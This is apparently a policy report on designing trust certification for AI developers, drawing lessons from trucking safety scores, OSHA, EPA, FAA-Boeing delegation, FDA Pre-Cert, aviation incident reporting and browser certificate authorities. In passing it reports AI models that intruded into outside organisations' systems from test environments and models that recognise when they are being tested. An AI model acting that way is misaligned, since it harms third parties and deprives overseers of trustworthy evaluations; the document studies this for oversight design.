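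FMCSA then divides the total by the carrier's exposure. In most categories, exposure is the number of inspections, weighted by age in the same way, so each clean inspection improves the carrier's score. For unsafe driving and crashes, exposure is the number of vehicles, adjusted for the miles they cover. FMCSA ranks the carrier against others with a similar number of inspections, violations or crashes. An ordinary freight carrier in the worst 35% of its group for unsafe driving, crashes or drivers' hours can expect a warning letter, an investigation or closer monitoring. For bus companies the cut-off is the worst 50%, because their crashes often do more harm.

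FMCSA does not rank carriers with very little data. To rank a carrier on drivers' hours, for example, it needs at least three inspections that found a violation. Carriers can also dispute entries on their records through a three-stage review that all states now follow, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA's DataQs revisions now implemented nationwide*.

### How well the scores predict crashes

In 2014, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) tested its Safety Measurement System and found that carriers the system had flagged in at least one category later had a crash rate 79% higher than carriers it had not flagged. *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (National Academies, 2017) reports that the rate rose with the number of categories flagged, from 2.69 crashes per 100 vehicles for carriers with none to 4.26 for those with one and 7.17 for those with five or more.

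The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, was more critical of the scoring system. For *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014), GAO recalculated the scores of 314,757 carriers from two years of data, then checked which carriers crashed in the following 18 months. Only 39% of the 7,201 carriers that the system labelled high risk crashed, so the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration could have sent its limited number of investigators to more than 4,000 carriers that had no crash in that period. Carriers outside the high-risk group accounted for almost nine-tenths of all crashes.

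The two findings are compatible. As a group, the high-risk carriers in GAO's study had 8.4 crashes per 100 vehicles, about two and a half times the average. But a carrier with one truck and two and a half times the usual risk will still probably go 18 months without a crash. Some of the 4,000 were no doubt dangerous but lucky, so the true rate of false alarms is lower than 61%, though nobody can tell from these figures how much lower. FMCSA can tolerate this uncertainty when deciding where to send investigators. A certifier has a harder job because it has to decide whether one particular company keeps its status.

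Most of the problems with the scores involved small carriers. About two-thirds of the carriers in the study had fewer than four vehicles, and inspectors rarely saw them. One extra violation could raise the violation rate of a carrier with five inspections 20 times as much as that of a carrier with 100. Among carriers with a score for unsafe driving, 96% of those with one vehicle were over the threshold for intervention, compared with 9% of those with 1,001 to 10,000. FMCSA defended this result, arguing that a small carrier gets a score only after several violations, despite having few vehicles on the road. GAO replied that one more violation, however minor, could move a one-truck carrier straight from having too little data for a score to being a priority for intervention.

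GAO found that the rates generally became more precise at around 10 to 20 observations. To illustrate the effect of a stricter standard, it recalculated the scores using only carriers with at least 20 inspections or 20 vehicles, depending on the category.

| | FMCSA's method | GAO's stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers with at least one score | 89,212 (28%) | 44,008 (14%) |
| Carriers labelled high risk | 7,201 | 6,007 |
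| Share of high-risk carriers that crashed within 18 months | 39.0% | 67.1% |
| High-risk carriers' share of all crashes | 10.5% | 19.1% |
| High-risk carriers' crashes per 100 vehicles | 8.38 | 8.25 |

The stricter standard does much better in every row except the last. Crashes per vehicle barely changed, so the carriers it picked out were no more crash-prone for their size than those FMCSA had chosen. They were mostly bigger, and a carrier with 50 trucks is far more likely to have at least one crash than a carrier with two. The stricter standard therefore helps a regulator that wants to prevent as many crashes as possible, but it is less useful for identifying careful companies. It also left 86% of carriers with no score. According to FMCSA, its parent department, the Department of Transportation, objected that the standard would limit the use of safety data.

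GAO advised more broadly that the precision of a score should match its use. At the time, FMCSA could declare a carrier unfit to operate only after inspecting it on site, or in a few other situations such as an imminent hazard, and GAO warned against basing that decision on thin data. The same caution would suit an AI certifier, which could visit a company because of a weak signal but would need stronger evidence to withdraw its status.

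The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested whether breaking particular safety rules predicted crashes among motor carriers. For 593 of the roughly 750 rules, fewer than 1% of carriers had a violation, which left too little data to judge those rules. Only two rules had a substantial and reliable link with crashes in every test. Sparse data could even make a worse record in a category appear to predict fewer crashes. Under the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's method, carriers over the threshold for drugs and alcohol had fewer crashes per vehicle than those below it, but under GAO's stricter standard they had more.

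### The case for counting small violations

Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the system. In 2017 they concluded that the general approach was sound and the method of singling out carriers was defensible, but that many of the details were improvised and based on expert opinion that nobody had properly tested.

The reviewers thought it was futile to predict crashes for individual carriers, because crashes are too rare at small companies and have many causes that are missing from the data. They preferred to look for carriers that neglect safety in general. A violation can be evidence of such neglect even if it is harmless in itself. For example, a broken light may never cause a crash, but a carrier that ignores broken lights may well be careless about maintenance, and that carelessness can cause one.

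The reviewers recommended a type of statistical model that is also used to assess teachers and rank hospitals. It treats each inspection item like an exam question and uses the pattern of answers to estimate a hidden quality, here the carrier's attention to safety. It also gives a margin of error for each ranking. The reviewers also asked FMCSA to find out how often its system wrongly singled out carriers and how often it missed ones it should have caught.

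FMCSA tried the model and rejected it as too complex and not accurate enough at identifying carriers for intervention. Instead, *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024) announced a simpler version of the existing system. It merges 959 violations into 116 groups and replaces the ten-point severity scale with two weights, because FMCSA's analysis showed that whether a violation had occurred mattered more than a finely graded weight. In FMCSA's tests, carriers flagged by the new version had 7.77 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with a national rate of 5.00. Their crash rate was 10% higher than that of carriers flagged by the current version. As of June 2026, the methodology still used the ten-point scale.

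### What carries over to AI

An AI certifier could easily copy FMCSA's formula, but it would have hardly any data to put into it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. In a group of 12, moving up or down one place changes a company's percentile rank by about eight points. Data on almost 315,000 carriers could not show which of 750 rules predict crashes, so data on a dozen developers will not show which safety lapses predict disasters. For years to come, the weights in any scoring system for AI developers would be matters of judgement, and a score calculated to one decimal place would look more precise than it was.

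The worst harms are even harder to forecast. Trucks and buses in the United States had about 125,000 crashes a year between 2009 and 2012, so FMCSA can check whether the violations it records tend to come before crashes. Nobody can run that check for a kind of AI catastrophe that has never happened. A certifier would have to rely on lesser events, such as an agent leaving its test environment or a team ignoring an alarm, much as the trucking reviewers relied on broken lights. This seems sensible, provided the certifier remembers that it is assuming these events predict catastrophes, since a company might be excellent at preventing small lapses and still be unprepared for a large one.

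Companies that search harder for incidents find more of them, which makes their records look worse. Two developers might have equal exposure and ten incidents each. If one searches all its logs and finds eight, while the other checks a small sample and finds two, the second looks four times safer, even after dividing by exposure. Trucking has less of this problem because outside officers carry out the inspections, but some states still cite certain violations more often than others. FMCSA considered adjusting for these differences and decided against it, partly because the adjustment did not identify risky carriers any better in its models.

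AI developers mostly search their own logs for safety problems, so a company that ran a scan as thorough as Anthropic's could lose its trusted status because of what it found, while a competitor that never looked kept its status. A certifier could reduce this problem by requiring every applicant to run the same search over the same share of its logs, having an outsider check the results, and comparing companies only on what that search finds.

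Audit results also go out of date at different speeds. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that some conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as developers change their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and findings to expire automatically when those conditions no longer apply. They suggest periodic in-depth reviews of governance and safety culture, which change more slowly, and continuous automated checks of the parts that change quickly.

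### What is likely to last

In the 2026 incidents, one mistake in how Anthropic ran its tests, a misunderstanding about internet access, exposed outside organisations to three of its models. It would have exposed them to a fourth if the company had tested one in the same environment. The models' behaviour varied much more. In Anthropic's reruns of the British incident, Mythos 5 attacked far more often than three other models did, so a certifier that treated its conduct as typical of Anthropic's models would have misjudged the other three. Good behaviour in tests is also an unreliable guide. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities may not show up before release.

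Trucking offers some evidence that safety problems continue after a company changes its name. Some carriers shut down and reopen under a new identity to escape their records. According to FreightWaves' *FMCSA Delivers on 30-Year Promise With Motus Registration System*, GAO found in 2012 that 18% of new applicants with signs of having done this were later involved in crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with 6% of other applicants. Some of those carriers may not have been escaping a record, since GAO relied on signs such as shared details. But the threefold difference suggests that much of the risk stayed with the people running the business.

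A good safety record may lose value when the people who built it leave, because it provides little evidence about their replacements. The National Academies suggested collecting figures on driver turnover, which they thought could reveal a good deal about how a carrier operates. An AI certifier could similarly ask about turnover in a developer's security and safety teams.

Security practice is probably the easiest of the lasting qualities to check, because an auditor can test who has access to a model's weights and whether test environments are isolated. Promises are also fairly easy to check if they have dates. For example, six companies pledged to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, so a certifier will be able to see in January 2027 which of them did. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors verify a company's claims and compare its practices with regulations, industry best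 practice and the company's own published policies.

Simply counting kept promises would reward companies that promise very little. A developer that names a test and a deadline may miss the deadline by a week and score worse than one that promised only "appropriate" testing, a commitment that is almost impossible to break. Companies also rewrite their frameworks, so a certifier should judge conduct against the version in force at the time and note any commitments that a company dropped shortly before it would have broken them. Judging every company against the same minimum standard, as well as its own promises, would remove much of the advantage of making vague ones.

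Candour is harder to measure because outsiders don't know what a company has kept to itself. One usable sign is how long a company takes to come forward. Anthropic took three days to contact the affected organisations, while OpenAI took ten to identify itself to Hugging Face. A certifier would need to see how each company behaved over several incidents before giving this difference much weight as evidence that Anthropic is more candid. The comparison covers only one episode each, and the two companies were dealing with different kinds of attack.

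## What happened when regulators relaxed oversight of companies with good records?

Several American regulators have relaxed oversight of companies they trusted, or planned to. The workplace safety and environmental agencies stopped routine inspections of well-run sites, or made them a low priority. The aviation regulator let Boeing approve much of its own design work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned to let trusted makers of medical device software release some products without prior agency review.

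Such a scheme can look successful because safer companies choose to join it (selection) or because joining makes companies safer. If certified factories have half the usual number of injuries, either could be the reason. Selection alone would justify inspecting those factories less while they stayed safe, but it would not show that the scheme had prevented any injuries. Members could even become slightly less safe because inspectors come less often, and still have better safety figures than the rest of the industry.

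### Factories and post offices

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) launched its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) in 1982. It had too few inspectors to visit more than a small fraction of workplaces and wanted to send them to the dangerous ones. OSHA admits individual sites, such as a factory or a post office, and takes them off its list for routine inspections. Inspectors still come after a death, a serious injury or a complaint. Members can fly a VPP flag, and some pay less for workers' compensation insurance.

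Nearly all members hold the top level, called Star. To reach it, a site needs injury and illness rates below its industry's average, a safety management system that has worked for at least a year, and no wilful violations in the previous three years. A team then spends about four days at the site checking records and interviewing workers.

The injury test is easier to pass than it sounds. A site compares its three-year average injury rate with the industry's rate for any one of the three most recent years, so it can choose the industry's worst year. Coglianese and Nash, in *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition*, give the petroleum industry's rates as 2.5 in 1999, 3.7 in 2000 and 1.4 in 2001. A refinery that averaged 3.0 would have passed by using the 2000 figure, even though the industry's three-year average was about 2.5. They say OSHA introduced this looser comparison in 2003,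 while GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) gives the date as 2008. Roughly half the sites in an industry could meet even a strict test of being better than average, yet OSHA has called the program's members "the best of the best". Four of OSHA's ten regions reported accepting between 83% and 99% of applicants.

GAO examined the 30 member sites where 32 workers died between January 2003 and August 2008. Five sites had withdrawn, and OSHA had put another five on a one-year conditional status. Three were waiting for inspectors to finish their work. The remaining 17 kept their status until their next scheduled review, which for Star sites came only every three to five years. One of the 17 had three separate fatal accidents. Another site stayed at Star level after inspectors cited it for ten violations related to a death, including seven serious ones and one for discrepancies in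 its injury records.

A death does not prove that a site is badly run, so OSHA may have been right to keep some of the 17 sites in the programme. But GAO found nothing in the programme's files to show that regional staff had reassessed the sites or considered removing them, so it had to reconstruct their decisions from interviews and inspection records.

The injury rates were unreliable. The rates that sites reported differed from those OSHA noted on its visits at 35% of the sites where GAO could compare them. One site reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7. In almost 80% of cases, OSHA's regional staff had not obtained the permission they needed to look at workers' medical records, so they could not check the rates properly. Some employees told GAO that managers used the rate requirement to press workers not to report injuries. Even by the reported figures, 12% of sites in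 2007 were above their industry's average on at least one measure.

Other evidence favours the programme. OSHA pointed out that members' injury rates were about 50% below their industry averages, and it would take a lot of under-reporting to explain a gap that size. Deaths are harder to hide than injuries, and they look low too. The federally run part of the programme covered very roughly half a million workers in those years, so 32 deaths is about one a year per 100,000 workers, compared with about four in the economy as a whole. The comparison is crude, because many work deaths happen on roads, farms and small building sites, which are rare in the programme, and OSHA's list of deaths may have been incomplete. Some workers told GAO that joining had got hazards fixed after years of complaints.

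None of this evidence shows whether the programme makes sites safer or attracts sites that were already safe. OSHA hired the polling company Gallup to study the programme, but only 34% of members completed the questionnaire, nobody checked their answers, and the study included no sites outside the programme. A before-and-after comparison could also mislead, because sites qualify when their recent injury rates are low. Some of those sites have been lucky, so their rates will tend to rise after they join even if the programme makes no difference.

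### What OSHA changed

OSHA accepted most of the criticism. Its acting head, Jordan Barab, wrote to GAO that the agency was concerned about the cases, but maintained that injury rates must remain part of any evaluation. Two months after GAO published its report, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs* (Barab, 2009) gave regional offices 30 days to make most of the changes. They now had to keep OSHA headquarters informed of every death at a member site and file a full chronology of their response.

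Progress was slow. Coglianese and Nash report that in 2013 the inspector general responsible for OSHA still found 157 members, or 9%, with injury rates above their industry's average. A site could stay in the programme for five or six years with rates that high, because OSHA might not notice until the next review and then allowed two years for improvement. Of the 1,421 sites that left in the programme's first 33 years, OSHA had terminated 31 and asked another 13 to leave because of their injury rates. Some of the others may have left before OSHA could remove them, but this probably doesn't explain most departures, because OSHA was trying to expand the programme. It had been setting its regions targets for new members, and membership more than doubled between 2003 and 2008.

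The rules are now stricter. Under OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026), a site becomes inactive within 30 days of a report that an employee has died, and OSHA asks it to take down its program flag. If the death was work-related and OSHA issues citations, OSHA's regional office must begin termination unless it decides, after meeting the site's managers, that the site should stay. This reverses the earlier default, under which officials had to justify removing a site. A member loses its status automatically if OSHA makes a final finding, under certain laws, that it retaliated against a whistleblower.

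The same manual adds two honours, Elite for sites with at least 15 consecutive years at Star level and Emeritus for those with at least 25. For much of that time OSHA did not readily remove weak sites, so long service may not be good evidence of safety.

### Performance Track

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) modelled its scheme, Performance Track, on OSHA's. Performance Track ran from 2000 to 2009 and admitted 783 facilities. An applicant needed an environmental management system, a record of past improvements, new targets that went beyond legal requirements, and a plan for keeping its neighbours informed. EPA rejected any facility with a criminal environmental conviction in the past five years or significant civil violations in the past three.

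In return, EPA made members a low priority for routine inspections. Some could report less often on air pollution or store hazardous waste on site for two or three times the usual period. EPA also praised members in press releases and arranged meetings with senior officials.

EPA reviewed applicants on paper and did not visit facilities before admitting them. Over the life of the scheme it made about 250 visits, enough to cover less than a third of the facilities it admitted. It accepted 75% of applications. Compliance problems were the most common recorded reason for rejecting a facility, but EPA's database listed no reason for 35% of unsuccessful applications.

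The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007) concluded that Performance Track lacked clear plans connecting its activities to its goals and had no measures to show whether it achieved the results EPA expected. According to Coglianese and Nash, the inspectors also compared a sample of members with the rest of their industries. Of 27 facilities, 22 released less toxic pollution than average, and 22 of 35 had better compliance records. EPA took this as proof that its members were leaders. But the program had promised to find top performers, and it had apparently admitted a good number that were worse than average, including 13 of the 35 on compliance. Only two of the 30 members whose targets the inspectors assessed had met all of them. EPA replied that the targets were deliberately ambitious and that members had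 met more than half.

Coglianese and Nash ran some of the best tests of who joined and why. Their first test compared five members with five facilities that had never applied, matched by industry, size, location and compliance history, and found no significant difference in environmental performance. Managers at the member facilities often called joining an easy decision because they already did most of what EPA asked. This suggests that EPA was claiming credit for improvements that would have happened anyway.

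A larger survey had similar results. Applicants cared more than other facilities about government recognition and consulted community and environmental groups more often. Both groups placed about the same value on avoiding inspections, which applicants rated at 3.23 on a five-point scale and other facilities at 3.22. The researchers called the members extroverts. Coglianese and Nash (2014) wrote in *Performance Track's Postmortem* that members "simply could not be shown to be top performers".

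This evidence does not show that the facilities EPA admitted were ordinary. Five pairs are too few to detect a modest difference, and only a third of the applicants who received the survey answered it. EPA's screening may also have worked better than the agency could prove. In an analysis of early applications, the facilities EPA admitted released far fewer pounds of toxic chemicals than those it did not admit, although the two groups did not differ significantly when releases were weighted by risk. *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track* (Rudavsky, 2010), which EPA commissioned from the research organisation RAND, described "mixed success" and encouraged the agency to keep looking for new approaches.

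Some AI developers also publish a great deal and spend a lot of time with officials, while others say little. The more open ones will probably apply for trusted status first, and their openness is useful because it makes them easier to check. But a certifier that examines only applicants can't tell whether they are safer than the companies that didn't apply. EPA had pollution data on thousands of facilities outside its scheme, though it didn't use them to make this comparison. An AI certifier would need some safety information from every developer, including those that never apply.

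### Boeing's authority to approve its own work

The FAA has used industry staff for approval work for decades. It once appointed them individually, but since 2009 Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization, under which the company selects and manages employees who make certain findings on the FAA's behalf. To qualify, a company must have sufficient staff, facilities and experience with the FAA's procedures. These requirements mainly test competence, and Boeing, which had been building airliners for decades, met them easily.

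The arrangement lets the company move faster and control its timetable, and it saves the FAA money. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that taking back all the work the agency delegated to industry would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

The FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Boeing's work included the safety assessment of MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. MCAS contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people.

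A review by the FAA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's work on it. Boeing had made the system considerably more powerful during development, and the FAA staff who needed to know did not get a full account of the change. The FAA's oversight office had about 45 people to supervise a programme involving some 1,500 Boeing employees. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had conflicts of interest and had not always passed on safety concerns. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

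The evidence against delegation itself is more mixed. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary reported in January 2020 that the system was effective and that the FAA should improve it rather than abandon it. American airlines also had an exceptionally good safety record in the decade before the crashes, while flying many aircraft that manufacturers had helped to certify. Delegation is therefore compatible with very safe flying, but it may not have caused the good record, because pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation improved over the same years.

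After the crashes, the FAA took back some tasks from Boeing. From late 2019 its own inspectors issued the certificate that each new 737 MAX needs before delivery, and from 2022 they did the same for the 787. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more say over which company employees could act for it and made it an offence for their managers to interfere with them. In 2022 Boeing asked for a five-year renewal of its authorisation. The FAA gave it three years, so that the agency could check sooner whether Boeing had made the required improvements.

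In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing. The failure was in manufacturing, not delegated design approval, but it showed that Boeing still had quality problems after five years of close attention. A month later, a group of experts requested by Congress found that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit in ways that made retaliation less likely but still left some opportunities for it.

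The FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for another three years from June 2025. Since September 2025, Boeing has again been able to issue final certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. At first, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. This lets the FAA compare its inspections with Boeing's, and frees FAA inspectors to work on the production line during Boeing's weeks.

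The FAA treated Boeing more flexibly than an all-or-nothing certificate would allow, but it never came close to ending the delegation, partly because it had too few engineers of its own. If it had ended the delegation, it would have had to hire thousands more or else stop or delay the work of one of the world's two main makers of large airliners. An AI certifier could end up in the same position if it let its own testing team shrink because trusted developers were doing the tests.

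### The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot

The FDA's scheme is the closest precedent for AI because its purpose was to identify software companies the agency could trust. Developers of medical software may want to update a product every few weeks, but the FDA's ordinary reviews are designed for devices that rarely change. In 2017 the agency chose nine companies for a pilot called Pre-Cert, short for precertification. They included Apple, Samsung, Roche, small firms and a non-profit that makes software for people with diabetes.

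The FDA proposed to judge each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a proactive culture. Companies could support their case with measures they already used, such as how quickly they fixed faults. A certified company could have released its lower-risk software without prior review and received a quicker review for the rest. In return, it would have had to collect data on how its products performed in use and share them with the FDA. One of the two proposed levels of certification was open to companies with little history in medical software.

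No company received the status. Existing law requires the FDA to judge individual devices, so the pilot could not give certified companies a different route to market. The agency could only try the new approach alongside an ordinary review, and the nine companies had few suitable products to submit. Several Democratic senators also questioned whether the agency had the legal authority to go further. The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that such a scheme would need new legislation.

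So the pilot can't show whether precertified companies would have made safer software, but it does show how hard it is to set a pass mark for good practice. The nine companies had different products and measured different things, and a company could be quick to fix faults partly because it released software with many of them. The plan to monitor products in use was probably the pilot's best feature, because the FDA could have used the results to check its appraisals. OSHA and EPA expanded their schemes for years without a comparable check.

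### Where the four schemes went wrong

| | Entry test | Checks afterwards | Withdrawing status |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPP | Let in sites little better than average | Left many injury rates unverified | 31 terminations in 33 years |
| Performance Track | No comparison with facilities outside the scheme | Visits to less than a third of members | Removed members that did not file reports; tolerated missed targets |
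| Boeing | Tested competence more than independence | Too few FAA staff, with incomplete information | Took back some tasks and shortened renewals |
| Pre-Cert | No agreed pass mark | Planned but never used in earnest | Never arose |

A stricter entry test would have helped Performance Track most. It would have done little to prevent Boeing's failures, because the company had the expertise the FAA was looking for and the failures came after it received the authority. The greatest weakness at OSHA was its reluctance to withdraw status. Its own inspectors had investigated the deaths, yet most of the sites stayed in the program.

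Stricter tests also discourage companies from applying. Coglianese and Nash found that the EPA's voluntary schemes with the largest benefits also had the hardest entry requirements and the fewest members. One that offered almost nothing had about 13,000 members, while one that offered substantial relief from regulation had eight. Low membership matters less for AI, where a dozen companies build most of the advanced models and a certifier could do useful work with three or four members. But if one of only three members is the country's leading developer, expelling it would be politically difficult, and officials would be tempted to delay.

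The older schemes also gave up less scrutiny when they trusted the wrong site. The United States has about 8 million workplaces and OSHA has about 2,200 inspectors, so a typical site could expect very few routine visits, and exempting it changed little. Regulators may examine every new model from a leading AI developer. Halving those checks would remove far more scrutiny than OSHA gave up by exempting a site, which makes Boeing the more worrying comparison.

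## Which events should count, and how heavily?

Officials are less likely to delay a decision about a leading developer if they have already decided how much each kind of event counts. Setting those weights is difficult, partly because they change how companies behave. For example, a company that loses standing for every incident it reports has a reason to look less hard for incidents.

### What makes one event worse than another

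The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) lists ten factors that the agency considers when it chooses a penalty. They include the danger the offender should have foreseen, whether the violation was deliberate, the offender's experience and attitude, and what an employer has already done about the violation. Most of these factors would also suit an AI certifier.

Certifiers can start with the harm an event caused, but that depends a good deal on luck. Suppose one company's agent deletes files that cost $20,000 to restore, while another's gets into a hospital's network and stops before it touches anything. The first did more harm, but the second could easily have done far worse. A scale based only on actual harm would have given Anthropic credit for the attack that its research model broke off, perhaps by luck. Possible harm is more a matter of opinion, but a certifier could limit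 the guesswork by asking what would have happened if one or two details had been different, and ignoring the worst outcome anyone can imagine.

Fault ranges from unforeseeable errors, to carelessness, to ignoring a warning or breaking a rule on purpose. Repetition matters because a second incident with the same cause suggests that the first repair failed. Two unrelated incidents are weaker evidence of neglect.

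The certifier can also look at whether the company found the problem itself, how quickly and fully it told others, and whether it fixed the cause. A company controls its response even when it could not have prevented the incident, so the response is useful evidence of how it will handle the next one. But it can't replace harm and fault as criteria, or a company could keep its status despite repeated disasters by responding well to each.

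Any trust scheme needs to give credit for disclosure. If every report hurts the company that makes it, managers will stop paying for log searches and staff will learn not to write things down. But reports must still count to some degree, or a company could report the same kind of break-out every month and remain certified.

### How aviation protects people who report

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once strayed into controlled airspace because another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction to stay out. He thought he had been cleared to enter. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* he explains that he reported the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which protected his identity and gave him limited immunity.

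The FAA started the programme in 1975 and arranged for NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA removes the names and returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, stamped with the time, as a receipt. The FAA undertakes not to ask for the reports or use them in enforcement. It can still act if it learns of a violation in some other way, for example from an air traffic controller, and that is when the pilot needs the receipt. The FAA may find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

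- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules during the five years before the event.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The five-year condition depends on findings, not reports. According to AIN's *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* (2007), pilots can file as many reports as they like but can use the waiver only once in five years. A pilot who reports a dozen mistakes that never reach the FAA can still use the waiver for a later one. An honest pilot therefore has little to lose by reporting, but a pilot whom the FAA catches twice in five years can expect a penalty the second time.

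The words "should have been aware" in the ten-day rule would be useful for AI. The reporting deadlines described earlier run only from when a developer discovers an incident, but under a rule like the FAA's, they would run from when a competent developer would have noticed it. However, someone who misses a strict deadline loses the main reason to report. Under the FAA's *AC 120-66C*, a review committee in the separate programmes for airline employees can accept a late report if it thinks that is best for safety.

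The aviation scheme's exclusions limit what an AI certifier could copy. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached, so the scheme protects people who report small errors and close calls. The 2026 intrusions look more like accidents, since they affected real organisations. Under similar rules, the developers would have received no waiver, although a certifier could still give them some credit for reporting the intrusions.

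Anonymity would also be hard to reproduce. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only about a dozen leading AI developers, and a description of the model would often identify the company. The FAA loses little by ignoring the reports because it has other ways to learn of violations. Justin Philip Flores, commenting on Accascina's article, points out that controllers can see an aircraft without waiting for the pilot to report, whereas the public knew nothing about the AI incidents until the companies chose to disclose them. He also doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity. A certifier that promised never to use a developer's reports might have almost nothing else to judge it by. It would do better to count a self-reported incident, but for much less than the same incident exposed by someone else.

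### The proposed exchange for AI incidents

The technology industry has proposed its own version of the aviation scheme. On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that includes Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published a draft proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names NASA's system as a model and describes the exchange's purpose as shared learning, not blame or enforcement.

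Members would report any incident in which an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or continues to probe a live target after its operator suspects it has no authorisation. They would also report some near misses and keep the evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's actions, and the credentials it used. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a member would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. It would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90.

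The draft states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that believing the environment was simulated does not remove the duty to report. Anthropic's July incidents would clearly have been reportable under the draft, which is much less certain under SB 53. Fault can affect how heavily an incident counts, but it should not determine whether a company has to report it, because the company would then be judging its own case before anyone else knew about the incident.

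Unlike ASRS, SAFE has no formal legal protection for companies that report. An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" anyway, but companies can easily support a draft that doesn't yet bind them. SAFE also differs in who receives the reports. Accascina argues that pilots trust NASA because it is a public body with no commercial interest in the outcome, while governments would take part in SAFE only as observers without control. He suggests keeping the reports confidential and making the lessons public, with narrow exceptions.

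Another way to reward reporting is to share safety information only with developers who contribute their own, as Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. This rewards a company without excusing it from anything. The incentive may be weak for the leading developer, which could have more to teach its competitors than to learn from them.

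If SAFE goes ahead, a certifier could ask it only whether a company had met its deadlines and filed its update on repairs, and take the facts of the incident from the company's reports to governments. A certifier will be tempted to demand members' confidential reports to SAFE, but members would then write those reports with their certificates in mind, or leave.

### How browsers judge certificate authorities

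Browser makers already run a trust scheme in which companies must publish their own failures. When someone visits a secure website, the browser checks a digital certificate showing that the site is genuine. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser keeps a list of the authorities it trusts. If a major browser drops an authority, that authority can no longer sell certificates that work for that browser's users.

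Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires certificate authorities to disclose every incident publicly, however small they think it is. An authority that doesn't finish the required follow-up on time must file a separate incident report about the delay. Google judges incidents case by case, without a points scale.

Because the duty is so broad, incidents are routine. A March 2026 briefing by Ben Wilson of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, listed 75, including 19 audit findings, 17 cases of wrongly issued certificates and 14 failures to disclose something properly (Wilson 2026, *Mozilla News*). When every authority has a few incidents on its record, one more report does little damage to its reputation, and browsers can concentrate on how the authority responds.

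Google decided on that basis in June 2024 to drop Entrust, one of the oldest authorities. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures, unmet commitments to improve and a lack of measurable progress after public incident reports. No court had ruled on any of this, and Google presented its conclusion as its own opinion. It did not apply a fixed look-back period. Chrome stopped trusting new Entrust certificates from 12 November 2024, but those already issued kept working until they expired. Entrust called the decision a disappointment, according to SoylentNews' *Chrome will distrust CA certificates from Entrust later this year*. It had already admitted procedural failures that spring, after Mozilla published a long list of its problems.

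Mozilla had reached a similar judgement about a smaller Austrian authority earlier that month. *Distrust dates for GLOBALTRUST 2020 CA* (Wilson, 2024) lists repeated failure to provide timely updates on incidents among the reasons, so poor handling of incidents had become a serious fault in itself.

In 2025 Google dropped Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telecoms company, and Netlock of Hungary, citing a pattern of late repairs and broken commitments. Chunghwa replied that it had missed a deadline for some security procedures but had since completed every update Google asked for, and that the decision had nothing to do with security holes or leaked keys (Taipei Times (2025)). A pattern is better evidence of future conduct than the absence of harm or later repairs, but Google was vague about how long this one had lasted. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) refers to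 behaviour "over the past year" in one place and to "the past several months and years" in another. A company could not have learned from this when its old failures would stop counting.

In July 2026 Google told Firmaprofesional, a Spanish certificate authority, that its system broke a rule in force since 15 June. The rule required authorities to keep website certificates separate from other kinds. Nobody was harmed, but Firmaprofesional (2026) admitted in its incident report that it had left three earlier messages from Google unanswered and had twice confirmed its intention to comply. The policy already set a consequence for this violation, a phase-out about 90 days after detection. Firmaprofesional accepted the phase-out and reported a seventh faulty certificate missing from Google's list of examples.

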